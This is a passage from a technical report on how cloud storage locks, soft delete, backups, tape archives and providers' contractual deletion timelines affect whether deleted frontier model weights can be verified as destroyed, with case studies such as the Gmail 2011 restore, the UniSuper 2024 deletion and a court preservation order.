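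A delete command can appear to succeed on a locked file. S3 rejects a request to delete a specific locked version, but if the request gives only the file's name, S3 adds a delete marker, reports success and leaves the locked version intact. A clean-up script that deletes by name could therefore log 200 successful deletions for 200 locked weights files.

To delete a file locked in governance mode, a user with the bypass permission must also include a special instruction in the request. The S3 web console adds this instruction automatically, so the same person could delete a file there but fail to delete it with a script that omits the instruction. Bypassing governance mode doesn't remove a legal hold, which someone must lift separately.

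AWS added event holds to S3 Object Lock on September 8, 2026 (*Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds*, 2026). They suit records that a company must keep for a set time after something happens, such as the end of a contract. The customer sets a duration, and the retention period starts only when someone releases the hold. If the duration is one year and the hold is released on January 1, 2027, the earliest deletion date is January 1, 2028. While the hold is on, the earliest deletion date moves forward each day, and shortening the duration does not move it back. AWS allows durations of up to 100 years, so an event hold in compliance mode could prevent the owner of a weights file from deleting it for a century after the hold is released, unless the owner closes the account.

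In Google Cloud, the soft delete period adds to the time a retention lock keeps a file. Suppose a developer uploads weights on January 1, 2027 to a bucket with a locked one-year retention policy and a 90-day soft delete period. The developer can first delete the file on January 1, 2028, and Google Cloud will permanently delete it no earlier than March 31.

### Why customers lock their data

Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. A victim with good backups can refuse, so attackers try to destroy the backups first, often using a stolen administrator password. Versioning alone is weak protection, since that password may also let the attacker delete old versions. A lock that prevents even the administrator from deleting backups also stops a thief who has the administrator's password. Microsoft describes its locked backup vaults as protection against malicious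 insiders as well as outside attackers. AWS suggests placing an event hold with a 30-day duration on every new object, so that a company has at least a month to notice an attack and recover.

These reasons are especially strong for frontier model weights, which are an obvious target for sabotage. A careful developer would probably lock at least one copy, and that copy would be the most certain to survive a later promise to delete. A developer could also use the lock as an excuse, by setting a long retention period in compliance mode shortly before a ban took effect and then truthfully telling inspectors that it could not delete the file. An inspector can ask when and why the developer set the lock, but the record may be incomplete. Microsoft keeps an audit log for policies that cover a whole container, but states that it does not audit changes to policies on individual versions.

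### What an administrator would have to check

Before stating that one weights file is gone from one account, an administrator would have to look well beyond the normal file listing. The names of the features differ between providers, but the list is much the same:

- Every bucket or container in every region, including soft-deleted ones. In Google Cloud, nobody can list the objects inside a deleted bucket until someone restores it.

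- All versions of every object, using the request that lists versions. If the developer may have renamed the file, the administrator should search by size and content as well as by name.

- Soft-deleted objects and, on Azure, the hidden snapshots left by overwriting. For each one, the administrator needs the period that applied when the deletion took place, since the current setting may be different.

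- Parts left over from uploads that never finished, which normal listings also omit.

- Retention dates, legal holds and event holds on each version. Azure can produce a daily inventory showing which blobs have such policies, but not for accounts that allow locks on individual versions.

- Disk snapshots in every region, whichever disk they came from, along with the archive tier, the Recycle Bin and any machine images, including disabled ones. AWS's *How do I resolve issues with deleting my Amazon EBS snapshot?* lists the common reasons why a snapshot refuses to go.

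- The disks themselves, attached or not, including those that engineers built from a snapshot.

- Backup vaults, with their soft-deleted contents and any soft-deleted vaults.

- Replication rules, past and present, and the list of accounts with which the customer has shared snapshots. Copies in those accounts need a separate check.

- Recent changes to versioning, soft delete and lock settings, and who made them.

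- The amount of data stored, before and after. Google Cloud reports the bytes in each bucket separately for live, noncurrent and soft-deleted objects. A missing 2 TB is easy to see in a single bucket, and a drop in live bytes matched by a rise in soft-deleted bytes means that the file is still there.

- The whole list again after the longest soft delete period has run out, to catch anything that someone restored in the meantime.

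## Backups and tape archives

An administrator who checked everything on that list still couldn't reach the provider's own disaster backups. Those backups are outside customers' accounts, so customers can't list them, restore files from them or make them expire early.

### The provider's backups and the customer's

Customers also make their own copies in backup vaults and archive storage classes. Microsoft markets Azure Archive Storage to organizations that keep petabytes of server and desktop backups for several years. These copies appear in the customer's account and on its bill, and the customer can delete them unless a lock prevents it.

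Some cloud backup services have misleading names. AWS sells a service called Tape Gateway, which lets a company's existing backup software write to what looks like a tape library. AWS compresses and encrypts the data and stores these "virtual tapes" in S3. Since March 2019, customers have been able to send new virtual tapes directly to its cheapest archive class (AWS, 2019). An inspector who finds a tape listed in an AWS account should therefore not conclude that a physical cartridge exists.

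Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in the company's handbook on running large services, distinguishes backups from archives by their use. Engineers can load a backup directly back into a working application, whereas an archive is for auditors and lawyers, who may be willing to wait a week for the data. A verifier has to consider both, because someone who wanted to keep a model could also wait a week to recover it.

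Providers with several replicas still need backups, because replication copies mistakes too. An accidental delete reaches every replica, probably before anyone notices it, and a bug in the software that runs the disks can damage every copy on them. Google therefore keeps some data on tape, which runs on different software. Blum, a Google engineer, argues in *Solidifying The Cloud*, a set of slides on the company's backups, that a bug in online storage is unlikely to reach an offline tape system. A customer's delete request doesn't reach the tapes either.

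### Google's backup cycle

Google Cloud keeps each of its daily, weekly and monthly snapshots for a fixed period, then marks the space as available and overwrites it with newer snapshots. Google Cloud (2018) described the cycle in almost the same words as the current document, so the practice may have changed little. Neither version specifies how many snapshots Google Cloud holds at a time, how long it keeps each kind or what medium it stores them on. The only figure is an overall limit of about six months, which the next section examines.

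Data stops entering new backups when Google Cloud has deleted it from its active systems, which can be weeks after the customer's request. Suppose a developer uploads weights on June 3 and deletes them on June 20, and Google Cloud finishes removing them from its active systems on July 10. A monthly snapshot taken on July 1 could still include the weights. The last copy would remain until that snapshot expired, though Google Cloud says it may destroy the encryption key sooner.

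Google Cloud could in principle delete the weights from each snapshot, but this would take a lot of work. It typically holds customer data in large aggregate snapshots, which record the state of a whole storage system with many customers' data mixed together. In a 10-petabyte snapshot, for example, the weights file would be 0.02% of the data, in pieces scattered throughout. To remove it, engineers would have to find every piece, rewrite the data around it, recompute the checksums and redundant data, and repair any later incremental snapshot that refers to the parts they had moved. They would have to repeat this for every daily, weekly and monthly snapshot that included the file. If they wait instead, each snapshot expires as a whole with no extra work.

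Old backups are also safer if no program can edit them. A program that could edit them to honor a customer's deletion request could also ruin them if it had a bug or if someone used it with a stolen password. A provider that built such a program for inspections like those used in arms control would weaken the protection of all its other customers.

### How data gets onto tape and off it

A tape library consists of many cartridges, a smaller number of drives, a few robots that carry cartridges to the drives, and a server that runs it all. Tape suits backups because it is cheap, but it is a highly sequential medium and usually far too slow for random reads and writes, according to *TALICS$^3$* (2024), a paper on simulating cloud tape libraries. The drive adds new data after the existing data in one long stream, so one customer's file lies between other customers' files. A separate catalog records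 which cartridge holds it.

No one can remove a single file from the middle of a tape, because writing there marks a new end of data and makes everything beyond that point unreadable in normal use. Backup software instead deletes the file's entry in the catalog. Some cartridges carry their own index. Tech Monitor describes one such format, LTFS (Linear Tape File System), which stores the index in one section of the tape and the contents in another. Deleting a file in this format changes the index but not the contents.

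Each backup on a tape cartridge has an expiry date, and the backup software returns the cartridge to a pool for reuse only after every backup on it has expired. A drive later writes over the tape from the beginning, replacing the old data only as far as the new data reaches. If the weights took up the last 2 TB of an 18 TB cartridge and the next job wrote 10 TB, the weights would still be on the tape. An ordinary drive won't read past the new end-of-data mark, though a specialist laboratory might be able to.

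One long-lived backup can delay the reuse of the whole cartridge it is stored on. When most of the data on a cartridge has expired, the software may copy the remaining live data to another cartridge and release the first one, much as compaction does on disks. Providers also have to copy whole collections when old cartridges or drives reach the end of their lives. *Hyperscale Archive/Cold Data Landscape* (Prewitt and Joshi, 2024), a presentation by two Microsoft employees, lists these migrations among the problems with current archive storage. After a migration, the old cartridges still hold the data, including any weights that were live at the time, until someone wipes or destroys the cartridges.

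Operators can also take cartridges out of the library and store them on a shelf or in another building. Carlos Sandoval Castro, who manages tape products at IBM, points out on the website of the LTO Program, a tape industry group, that nobody can remotely read, change or delete data on a cartridge that has left its drive. This protects the data from hackers, but it also means that a delete command has no effect on a shelved cartridge until someone fetches it and loads it.

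Google learned how much work this involves in March 2012, after a faulty deletion program removed about 600,000 audio tracks that Google Music users had not asked to delete. The company had copied 436,223 of them to encrypted tapes and sent the tapes to off-site storage. The other 161,000 or so were deleted before they had been backed up. Engineers matched each backed-up track to a backup and each backup to particular tapes, then recalled 5,337 tapes holding 1.5 petabytes. According to Google, an outside vendor left 1,862 of them out of the first delivery, and 17 tapes were bad.

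Google was able to trace individual files to individual tapes within days, which is somewhat encouraging for a verifier. The vendor's mistake is less reassuring, because it missed more than a third of the cartridges and Google noticed because it needed the data. If the order had been to destroy the cartridges, nobody would have been waiting for the missing ones. An inspector would have to compare the serial numbers in the catalog with those of the cartridges actually destroyed.

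Destroying one cartridge may not be enough, because the provider may be able to rebuild its contents from others. Google recovered the data on its bad tapes from additional "redundancy tapes", a method Blum compares to RAID 4, in which one extra disk holds parity data for a group of others. Blum also explains that Google's backup system sent each job to whichever site had capacity, and that operators could move tapes between sites. The tapes for a file stored in one country could be in another.

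Write-once cartridges are the tape equivalent of a retention lock. A drive can add data to one but won't overwrite what is already there, so backup software can't return the cartridge to the pool of reusable tapes when its backups expire. Anyone who wants the data gone has to destroy the cartridge or, if the data is encrypted, every copy of the key.

### How many models fit on one cartridge

The current generation of the open format, Linear Tape-Open (LTO), is LTO-10, with cartridges that hold 30 TB or 40 TB before compression. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM and Quantum, which control the format, announced the 40 TB version in November 2025, according to StorageNewsletter's *LTO Program Announces New 40TB LTO-10 Tape Cartridge Specifications* (2025), and Fujifilm planned to ship it from January 2026. IBM says the 40 TB cartridge holds 122% more than the previous generation, which puts LTO-9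 at 18 TB.

| Cartridge | Native capacity | Number of 2 TB weights files |
|---|---|---|
| LTO-9 | 18 TB | 9 |
| LTO-10, smaller | 30 TB | 15 |
| LTO-10, larger | 40 TB | 20 |

Manufacturers also advertise a compressed capacity of 100 TB for the largest cartridge. That assumes the data shrinks by a factor of 2.5, which is unrealistic here, since trained weights compress much less than text does and encrypted files hardly at all. At the native speed of 400 MB per second, one drive would write the weights in under an hour and a half:

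2 TB ÷ 400 MB per second = 5,000 seconds ≈ 83 minutes

Fujifilm's 40TB Ultrium tape cartridge is 0.8 inches thick, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fujifilm to begin shipping 40TB Ultrium tape cartridges in January 2026*, and would fit in a coat pocket. A developer with a single tape drive could make a durable private copy of the weights in an afternoon. The cloud account would have no record of the copy except the download, if the weights came from there.

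The same figures show what it costs to clear a file from a full cartridge. To remove 2 TB of weights from a 40 TB cartridge early, the operator would have to copy the other 38 TB elsewhere:

38 TB ÷ 400 MB per second = 95,000 seconds ≈ 26 hours

Before wiping the old cartridge, a provider would have to copy the data it needs to keep onto another one, which would tie up two drives for more than a day, one reading and one writing. A provider might do this once for a treaty inspection if the file were on only a few cartridges, but it could hardly do it for every customer's every deletion.

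### Which cloud archives use tape

Microsoft is fairly open about its hardware. Prewitt and Joshi show Azure racks with solid-state drives, hard disks and tape, and describe archive storage that holds exabytes of data and trillions of objects across hundreds of data centers. The slides don't show which service tier uses which medium, so an inspector could not conclude that every file in Azure's archive tier is on tape. Google has confirmed using tape to back up Gmail and Google Music, but those accounts are from 2011 and 2012 and are about its consumer services.

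AWS does not disclose what storage media its archive classes use. When it launched Glacier Deep Archive in March 2019, it set the price to compete with off-site tape storage and promised retrieval within 12 hours, both of which would suit a tape system. Tech Monitor asked whether tape was involved, and AWS replied, "We don't specify the type of storage media used." Hamilton, an AWS engineer, wrote about the original service in the blog post *Glacier*. When a reader asked him about the technology in late 2019, he replied that AWS does not commit to using one technology for all patterns of access. He added that different competitors had chosen tape libraries, slow disks and optical drives.

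Trade journalists are more certain. CIO Insight's *What do Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, and IBM Have in Common?* calls AWS's heavy use of tape one of the industry's worst-kept secrets, but the claim rests on reputation because AWS has not commented publicly. The storage medium affects how long residual copies last. Deleted data on a busy disk may be overwritten within weeks, while data on an archived tape can remain for years. A verifier would need AWS to disclose the medium, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, to judge what remains after a deletion from Deep Archive.

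### Minimum charges and retention

Archive classes usually have a minimum storage period, which sets the least time a customer is billed for and doesn't require the data to be kept that long. In Azure's archive tier, the period is 180 days. A customer who deletes a file on day 10 pays an early deletion charge for the other 170 days, but the file becomes inaccessible immediately, subject to any soft delete or lock, and the charge does not oblige Microsoft to keep anything. The period is easily mistaken for a rule about how long the data remains. For example, Altaro's *Why you should be using Azure Archive Storage*, an article by a backup software company, says data "needs to remain" in the tier for at least 180 days.

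AWS's price list shows that Glacier Deep Archive's 180-day minimum charge has little to do with the storage itself. S3 Intelligent-Tiering, which moves objects between tiers automatically, offers an archive tier with the same performance and, according to AWS, no minimum duration.

An early deletion fee could help an inspector, because the invoice shows, for reasons unrelated to the inspection, that the customer deleted or moved a certain amount of data before the minimum storage period ended. A fee for 2 TB in the week the developer claims to have deleted its weights would support the claim, but it would not show whether other copies existed. The 180-day minimum in these price lists is unrelated to the 180 days in Google Cloud's deletion commitment.

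### How a restore brings deleted data back

A restore returns a system to its state at the time of the backup, including any files deleted since. Suppose a provider backs up a storage system on Sunday, a developer deletes its model weights on Tuesday, and a software fault corrupts the system on Thursday. If engineers restore Sunday's backup on Friday, the weights come back even though nobody decided to keep them, and the developer may not know.

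To prevent this, operators can keep a separate record of what was deleted and when. After a restore, and before users regain access, a program repeats every deletion made since the backup. The record must be outside the system being restored, since the restore would otherwise roll it back too. It must also last as long as the oldest backup that anyone might use. If an operator kept deletion records for 30 days and backups for 90, restoring a two-month-old backup could bring back files whose deletion records were already gone.

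Databases have a built-in version of this method. They write each change to an ordered log, and after a failure the operator loads a backup and replays the log up to a chosen moment. Replaying past a deletion removes the item again, while stopping just before it keeps the item. Companies use this to recover from accidents, and a developer could use it to recover weights it had officially destroyed.

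Replay is harder in a large service that spreads its data over several stores. Google says that merging restored data with the current state is a significant complication, and that a tool that could return all of an application's stores to one chosen moment, at acceptable speed and cost, is not feasible. Restoring a system from one full backup made three years ago and daily incremental backups since would require processing more than 1,000 backups in order. Google Cloud's description of its deletion process does not mention replay, so a verifier would have to ask the provider whether it keeps a deletion record and has ever tested it.

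Recovery work can also delay genuine deletions. During the Google Music incident, engineers switched off the faulty program to protect users' tracks. The same program handled users' real delete requests, so Google had to either delay those requests or risk deleting more tracks by mistake. An inspector should ask the provider whether any incident interrupted deletion between the developer's request and the inspection.

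### Gmail in 2011

On February 27, 2011, some Gmail users found their inboxes empty. Google first estimated that 0.08% of users were affected and corrected this to 0.02% the next day, according to *Gmail Outage Highlights Google's Restoration Response* (Boulton, 2011). With about 150 million users, that would be some 30,000 people. *Google Turns to Tape to Rescue Lost Gmail* (Miller, 2011) reports that a bug in a software update had deleted several of the stored copies, so replication could not help.

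The tapes were offline, and the bug did not reach them. Google restored the accounts from a tape system called GTape. It had rehearsed large restores from GTape but had never before used it to restore live data on a large scale. Its engineers recovered more than 99% of the data before their own estimated deadline. Ben Treynor, a Google engineering executive, explained in eWeek's *Gmail Bug Squashed, Access Restored for Most Users* that the work took hours because loading tape is slow, while switching to another data center would have taken milliseconds. Blum says the whole restore took less than two days. He gives no tape count, but calculates that a press guess of 200,000 tapes would have kept about 8,000 drives busy for that time.

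Google did not publicly disclose its tape backups of Gmail until it had to use them to recover lost emails. Weintraub (2011), in *Google goes to the tape to get lost emails back*, wrote that he hadn't known the company still used tape. A verifier who used Google's public documents in January 2011 to list every place a deleted email might survive would have missed a complete backup of Gmail. Google publishes far more about deletion today, but the episode is a reason for verifiers to ask providers for an inventory of their backup systems instead of compiling one from their websites.

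### UniSuper in 2024

In early May 2024, Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund that had over A$135 billion invested for more than 647,000 members as of March 2024. UniSuper ran much of its business on this private cloud, a group of machines that Google Cloud reserved for it. It held hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. Members lost access to services for more than a week.

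Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (May 24, 2024) traces the mistake to early 2023, when Google staff set up UniSuper's private cloud with an internal tool and left one field blank. The system filled in a fixed one-year term without anyone realizing, and deleted the private cloud when the year was up. UniSuper received no warning because Google sends warnings only when a customer has requested the deletion. Google has since withdrawn the tool and checked its other private clouds for the same problem.

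Accounts differ on what survived. In a joint statement with Google Cloud on May 8, UniSuper (2024) said that it had duplicated its systems in two geographies, that the deletion had affected both, and that backups held by another service provider had helped it recover. Google Cloud's later account describes one private cloud spread over two zones in a single region. According to that account, UniSuper's backups in Google Cloud Storage in the same region survived, and these and third-party backup software were "instrumental" in the restoration. This contradicts the earlier report in ITPro's *‘Multi-cloud all the way’* that Google deleted the account "complete with backups".

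Google Cloud's account is probably more reliable, since it followed an internal review and UniSuper's website now refers readers to it. The two accounts are compatible if UniSuper had backups in both places. But both come from the companies involved, and neither lists what each backup contained.

In either account, the two synchronized copies disappeared together, and the backups remained because they were in a different service or with a different company. A model developer that shut down a private cloud holding its weights would probably leave the same kinds of backup behind. The shutdown record would be accurate but would not list them. An inspector would do better to start with the backup software, whose catalog should show what it copied, when, and to which provider.

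## The deletion timelines that providers publish

UniSuper recovered because copies of its systems remained after the originals were deleted. A verifier needs the date by which the last such copy must be gone. The large cloud providers publish several deletion periods that seem to provide this date, but they differ in what event starts them, whether they cover backups, and whether a customer could enforce them.

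### Google Cloud's 180 days

Google Cloud publishes the most detailed timeline. When a customer requests deletion, its systems typically mark the data for deletion immediately, and Google Cloud aims to complete this step within 24 hours. A recovery period of up to 30 days may follow, depending on the service and what the customer deleted. For example, if a customer shuts down a whole project, Google Cloud can suspend the project's services for up to 30 days before it starts removing anything.

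Removing the data from active systems generally takes about two months from the request. Google Cloud explains that this is usually enough time for two major garbage collection cycles, so one cycle probably takes a month or less. Backups take the longest, and Google Cloud designs its backup cycle so that deleted data expires within six months of the request. As of May 2024, Google Cloud commits only to an overall maximum of about six months, or 180 days. The 24 hours is a goal, the two months is a typical duration, and the six months for backups is a design target.

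These figures also limit how long Google Cloud can keep its own routine backups, which it does not publish. Active systems may hold the weights until about day 60, so a backup made on day 59 could include them, and that backup has to expire by day 180:

180 − 60 = 120 days

If Google Cloud kept a backup for much longer than four months, it would miss its published deletion timeline, unless it destroyed the encryption key first, which it says it may do. An inspector could ask the company to confirm the estimate.

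Some services delete data faster. Google Cloud's Conversational Analytics API, which lets people ask questions about company data in plain language, finishes deleting a conversation within 63 days. The conversation is in soft delete for the first 30 days, but the customer cannot restore it during that time. The 63-day limit applies only to this service, not to a weights file in Cloud Storage.

Closing an account may also leave its projects in place. If several people own a project that doesn't belong to an organization, Google Cloud keeps the project until every owner has left it or deleted their account. An inspector who is shown a closed account should ask who else owned its projects.

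### When Google's clock starts

Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* makes the 180-day limit contractual. If a customer deletes data during the contract and that data "cannot be recovered by Customer", the deletion counts as an instruction to Google, which must then remove the data from its systems as soon as reasonably practicable and within 180 days.

The contractual deletion period therefore starts when the customer can no longer restore the file, which may be long after the delete request. In a bucket with the default soft delete period of seven days, Google has until day 187 after the request to delete the data. If the developer has chosen the longest soft delete period, 90 days, Google has until day 270. In Google Cloud's description of its process, the six months start at the request, but a customer could enforce only the contract.

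The rule makes sense for ordinary customers, since Google cannot destroy a file that it must keep restorable. But the rule also lets a developer delay the start of the deletion timeline by choosing a longer soft delete period before deleting anything.

When the whole contract ends, Google may allow a recovery period of up to 30 days and then has up to 180 days to delete the data, for a maximum of 210 days. The deletion instruction expressly includes existing copies. If Google also processes the same data under another agreement with the customer, the instruction takes effect only when that agreement ends. An inspector would need to see every contract between the developer and Google, because a smaller one might keep the data in place for years.

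The 180-day limit applies to whatever a customer stores, so it covers model weights as well as personal data. It doesn't appear to cover Google's own models, since the addendum is a contract between Google and its customers.

### Microsoft at the end of a subscription

When a subscription ends, Microsoft commits to keeping the customer's data for 90 days in an account with limited functions. It then disables the account and deletes the data within another 90 days, so deletion can take up to 180 days in total. These terms are in the April 2025 version of its data protection addendum, which is part of its contracts (Microsoft, 2025). They do not cover free trials or LinkedIn services.

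The addendum's deletion clause does not mention backups. Microsoft says on a public page about data management that the deletion includes "any cached or backup copies", and that the second 90 days apply to services within the scope of its product terms. A verifier relying on the contract alone would have to argue that "Customer Data" includes backup copies. It probably does, but Google's wording is clearer.

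Microsoft keeps the data for the first 90 days so that the customer can extract it. A developer that cancelled its subscription and announced that the weights would be deleted could spend those 90 days downloading them. According to Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*, storage becomes read-only after cancellation, which prevents changes but not copying. The same document gives a wait of 30 to 90 days before permanent deletion, while the addendum gives 90 days. The addendum's figure is safer for calculating the latest possible deletion date.

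Customers can shorten the process by deleting an Azure subscription themselves, which they can do from seven days after cancelling it. Microsoft's support staff can also issue a lockout code for faster removal. Three days after an administrator enters the code, Microsoft deletes all user data, including documents and email under a hold in Microsoft 365's SharePoint Online and Exchange Online. According to Microsoft's documentation, locked files in Azure storage cannot be deleted early, so an inspector should not assume that the code would work there.

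### Microsoft when the customer stays

When a customer deletes data but keeps its subscription, the deletion timeline depends on the product. In Microsoft 365, Microsoft keeps customer content for at most 30 days after a user or administrator deletes it, and for at most 180 days after a subscription ends. After that the data is "commercially unrecoverable", a phrase that may leave room for recovery by a well-funded laboratory. Few developers would store a 2 TB weights file in Microsoft 365, and the 30-day limit does not apply to Azure, though it could easily be misquoted that way.

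For Azure, the addendum guarantees that customers can delete their data at any time during the subscription, but it sets no deadline for Microsoft to complete the deletion. Microsoft's *Azure Data Subject Requests for the GDPR and CCPA*, a guide to requests under European and Californian privacy law, gives a timeline only for user accounts and the logs about them, which is 30 days of soft delete and then removal within 30 more. For files in storage, the guide refers customers to each service's documentation.

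The closest thing to a figure for Azure files is an old one. In an account of its practice as of September 2014, Microsoft estimated that new data overwrites deleted data within two days in nearly all cases, and Molesky repeated this in 2017. Microsoft also held deleted storage accounts for two weeks in case of mistakes, and advised customers in a hurry to delete the individual blobs before the account. But it did not guarantee a date for any of this. It compared the survival of leftover data on its disks to a half-life, with a 50% chance that a given piece is still there after some number of days, 25% after twice as long, and so on, without ever reaching zero. If the half-life is *h* days, the share left after *t* days is:

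(1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

The 2014 account gives no value for *h*, and the result depends heavily on it. With a half-life of one day, about one piece in a billion would be left after 30 days. With a half-life of ten days, it would be an eighth after 30 days and about one piece in 262,000 after 180. For the weights file split into 375,000 fragments in an earlier example, a ten-day half-life would leave about 47,000 fragments after a month and one or two after six months. "Rarely more than two days" suggests that the half-life was short, at least on busy servers. The 2014 account sets no upper limit on how long old data could remain on the disks inside the machines that run customers' software, which are the disks a developer would use to load a model.

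Microsoft may also start the clock without any request. Its product terms allow it to treat a custom model in Azure AI services as an expired subscription once nobody has called or modified it for 90 days, among other conditions. If Microsoft used this option, the model could remain for up to 270 days after its last use:

90 days inactive + 90 days' retention + 90 days for deletion = 270 days

Microsoft has discretion over the decision, so a verifier could not rely on it to remove a model that a developer had only stopped using.

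### What AWS leaves open

AWS publishes when it will start deleting data, but not when it will finish. According to an AWS security paper quoted in TechTarget's *How Azure, AWS, Google handle data destruction in the cloud*, AWS generally makes a deleted object unreachable within several seconds, but the quoted passage gives no time for reclaiming the storage. Kenneth Hartman, the security consultant who wrote the article, judged Google's documents the most transparent of the three providers' on how deleted data leaves backups. He also cautioned customers not to assume that a provider backs up their data unless the contract specifies it.

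When a customer closes its account, AWS waits 90 days before closing it permanently. During that time, the customer can access its files only by reopening the account, which requires contacting AWS and paying any outstanding bill. This suits a verifier better than Microsoft's arrangement, because reopening an account leaves a record of messages and renewed charges. After the 90 days, AWS deletes the remaining content, except for the settings of CloudTrail, its activity log. Its guide to closing accounts gives no deadline for completing the deletion and doesn't mention backups.

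The 90 days matter most for files locked in S3's compliance mode, which a customer can remove early only by closing the account. AWS also lets an organization close only 10% of its member accounts (or 10 accounts, if that is more) in any 30-day period. A developer with 300 accounts could close 30 at a time, so it would need at least ten rounds, the last no earlier than day 270. AWS would start deleting the contents of the last accounts around day 360. The developer could delete unlocked files directly in the meantime.

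The AWS Customer Agreement, last updated on June 1, 2026, sets a minimum retention period but no maximum. AWS promises not to remove a customer's content as a result of termination for the first 30 days, unless AWS ended the contract for cause or to comply with the law or a government's request. A government that wanted weights removed quickly could therefore press AWS to terminate the developer's service without causing AWS to breach the 30-day promise, but nothing in the agreement would then require AWS to delete the weights by any date.

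AWS's terms for its separate European Sovereign Cloud come closer to a deletion clause. In them, AWS (2025) commits to deleting data when the customer requests it through AWS's tools, up to 90 days after the contract ends, by which time the customer must have closed its accounts. These terms set no deadline for completing the deletion either. They also define customer data as personal data, so the clause would not normally cover a weights file.

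AWS may delete data faster than its competitors, but outsiders have no published figure to check it against.

### The periods compared

| Provider and event | What starts the clock | Maximum period | Are backups covered? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, customer deletes data | Customer can no longer recover it | 180 days | Yes, all of Google's systems | Contract |
| Google Cloud, contract ends | End of the contract | Up to 30 days' recovery, then 180 days | Yes | Contract |
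| Azure, customer deletes a file | Delete request | None published | Not stated | No commitment; older accounts describe typical practice |
| Microsoft 365, customer deletes content | Deletion by a user or administrator | 30 days | Not stated | Published policy |
| Azure and Microsoft 365, subscription ends | Expiry or termination | 90 days' retention, then 90 days | Yes, according to Microsoft's public page | Contract for the periods |
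| S3, customer deletes an object | Delete request | None published | Not stated | Description of practice |
| AWS, customer closes its account | Closure | 90 days' wait, then no limit | Not stated | Documentation |

A developer that deletes its weights will usually keep its cloud account for other work. Of the three providers, only Google Cloud contractually limits how long deletion can take while the account stays open. For a file deleted from Azure or S3, a verifier would have to negotiate a deadline with the provider. Closing the account would give a firm date on Azure but not on S3.

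### How a backup can last until day 544

Google's contract allows a long delay even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose a developer on Google Cloud makes a backup every month and keeps each one for 365 days. It deletes its weights on day 0, and the latest backup ran the day before, on day −1. That backup expires on its own schedule:

−1 + 365 = day 364

Until then the developer could restore the weights, so Google's 180 days have not begun for that copy. When they do begin, Google has until:

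364 + 180 = day 544

The weights could therefore remain on Google's systems for almost 18 months after the developer honestly deleted them. If the backup software stores its copies in a bucket with the default soft delete period, the backup stays there for another seven days after it expires, and the limit becomes day 551. The example assumes that a backup expiring on a schedule the customer set counts as the customer deleting it, which seems the natural reading of the contract.

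The contractual limit for deletion is day 544, but the last copy would probably be gone sooner, since deletion from active systems generally takes about two months. An inspector who visited on day 180, believing that the published period had run out, would arrive 184 days before the backup expired, when the developer could still restore the complete model.

If the developer deletes its backups by hand on day 0, the limit falls back to day 180, or day 187 with the default soft delete. A verifier should insist on this rather than wait for the backups to expire on schedule. The developer can't delete a backup by hand if a retention lock protects it, and a five-year lock on a single copy would push the limit past day 2,000. On Azure or AWS, the developer could work out when its own backup expired, but neither provider publishes a number of days to add to that date.

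### Exceptions in the contracts

All three providers allow themselves to keep data for legal reasons. Google's 180-day limit does not apply where the law requires storage. If European data protection law governs the data, only a requirement under European law counts. Otherwise, a requirement under any applicable law is enough. Microsoft may keep data when its addendum authorizes this, and its privacy documentation also allows retention that the law requires.

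Law Insider's *Common use of Return or Deletion of Customer Data Clause in Contracts*, part of a database of contract wording, includes a broader exception from an AWS agreement. Customers may retrieve or delete their remaining data for 90 days after termination, unless the law or a government order prohibits this or doing so "could subject AWS or its Affiliates to liability". AWS would presumably be the first to judge what might make it liable. The deletion clause in the December 2025 terms for the European cloud omits this wording.

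These exceptions could operate without the developer's knowledge. AWS promises to notify customers of government orders to disclose their content, unless doing so would break the law. If a secret order required a provider to keep a copy, the developer might report in good faith that every copy was gone.

Only the customer can enforce these contracts, and a developer that secretly wanted a copy to survive would have no reason to complain that its provider had been slow. The sums at stake may also be small. AWS's agreement limits each side's liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer paid for the service concerned over the previous 12 months, and rules out claims for the value of the content. If storage costs $23 per terabyte per month, the cap for a 2 TB weights file is:

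2 TB × $23 × 12 months = $552

AWS can also change its terms by posting a new version. If an international agreement relied on a provider's deletion period, the states involved would need their own contract with the provider, with penalties that reflected the value of a frontier model.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

In 2025 a court suspended a published deletion period for millions of people. OpenAI's practice was to remove deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that conversations users had deleted might contain evidence. On May 13, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge at the federal court in Manhattan, ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had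 asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI objected, and District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. The order did not affect the versions of ChatGPT for large companies and universities, or business customers who had arranged for OpenAI not to store their data. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved on October 9.

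OpenAI's duty to preserve deleted chats lasted 136 days. A chat deleted on May 14 disappeared from the user's account as usual and would normally have been gone from OpenAI's systems by June 13, but OpenAI still had it in September. When the duty ended, OpenAI resumed its 30-day practice for new deletions but kept, under a legal hold, a limited set of the data it had already preserved from April to September. The data starts in April because chats deleted in the weeks before the order had not yet been removed when it arrived.

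A court could do the same with model weights. Publishers and authors have sued several AI developers over their training data, and a model might be evidence of what its developer copied. If a judge ordered a developer to preserve a model that an international agreement required it to destroy, the developer could not obey both the order and the agreement. The states drafting such an agreement would have to decide which takes priority, or arrange for the court to hold a sealed copy, which inspectors would have to track as a residual copy. An inspector should ask the developer and each of its providers for a list of preservation orders and legal holds that might cover the weights, including those that have ended, and for a record of what happened to the data after they ended.

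## Overwriting, key deletion and retired drives

Even after all locks, legal holds and backup schedules have ended, the weights remain readable on the provider's drives until the provider overwrites them or destroys the key that decrypts them. The provider overwrites them only when someone else needs the space. Destroying the key can make every copy unreadable at once, but it fails if anyone has kept the key or has a copy that can be read without it.

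### Freed blocks and the next customer

Freed blocks keep their old contents until something overwrites them, so a provider has to either wipe them or, as Azure does, hide the contents from the next customer to receive the blocks.

In 2013 DigitalOcean, a New York company that rents out virtual machines, did not reliably wipe disk space before giving it to new customers. Customers who created a new machine could find pieces of earlier customers' files by reading the raw blocks of its disk. DigitalOcean offered wiping as an option, but a program that deleted machines through the company's programming interface had to request it. After a user publicized the problem that December, the company made wiping the default.

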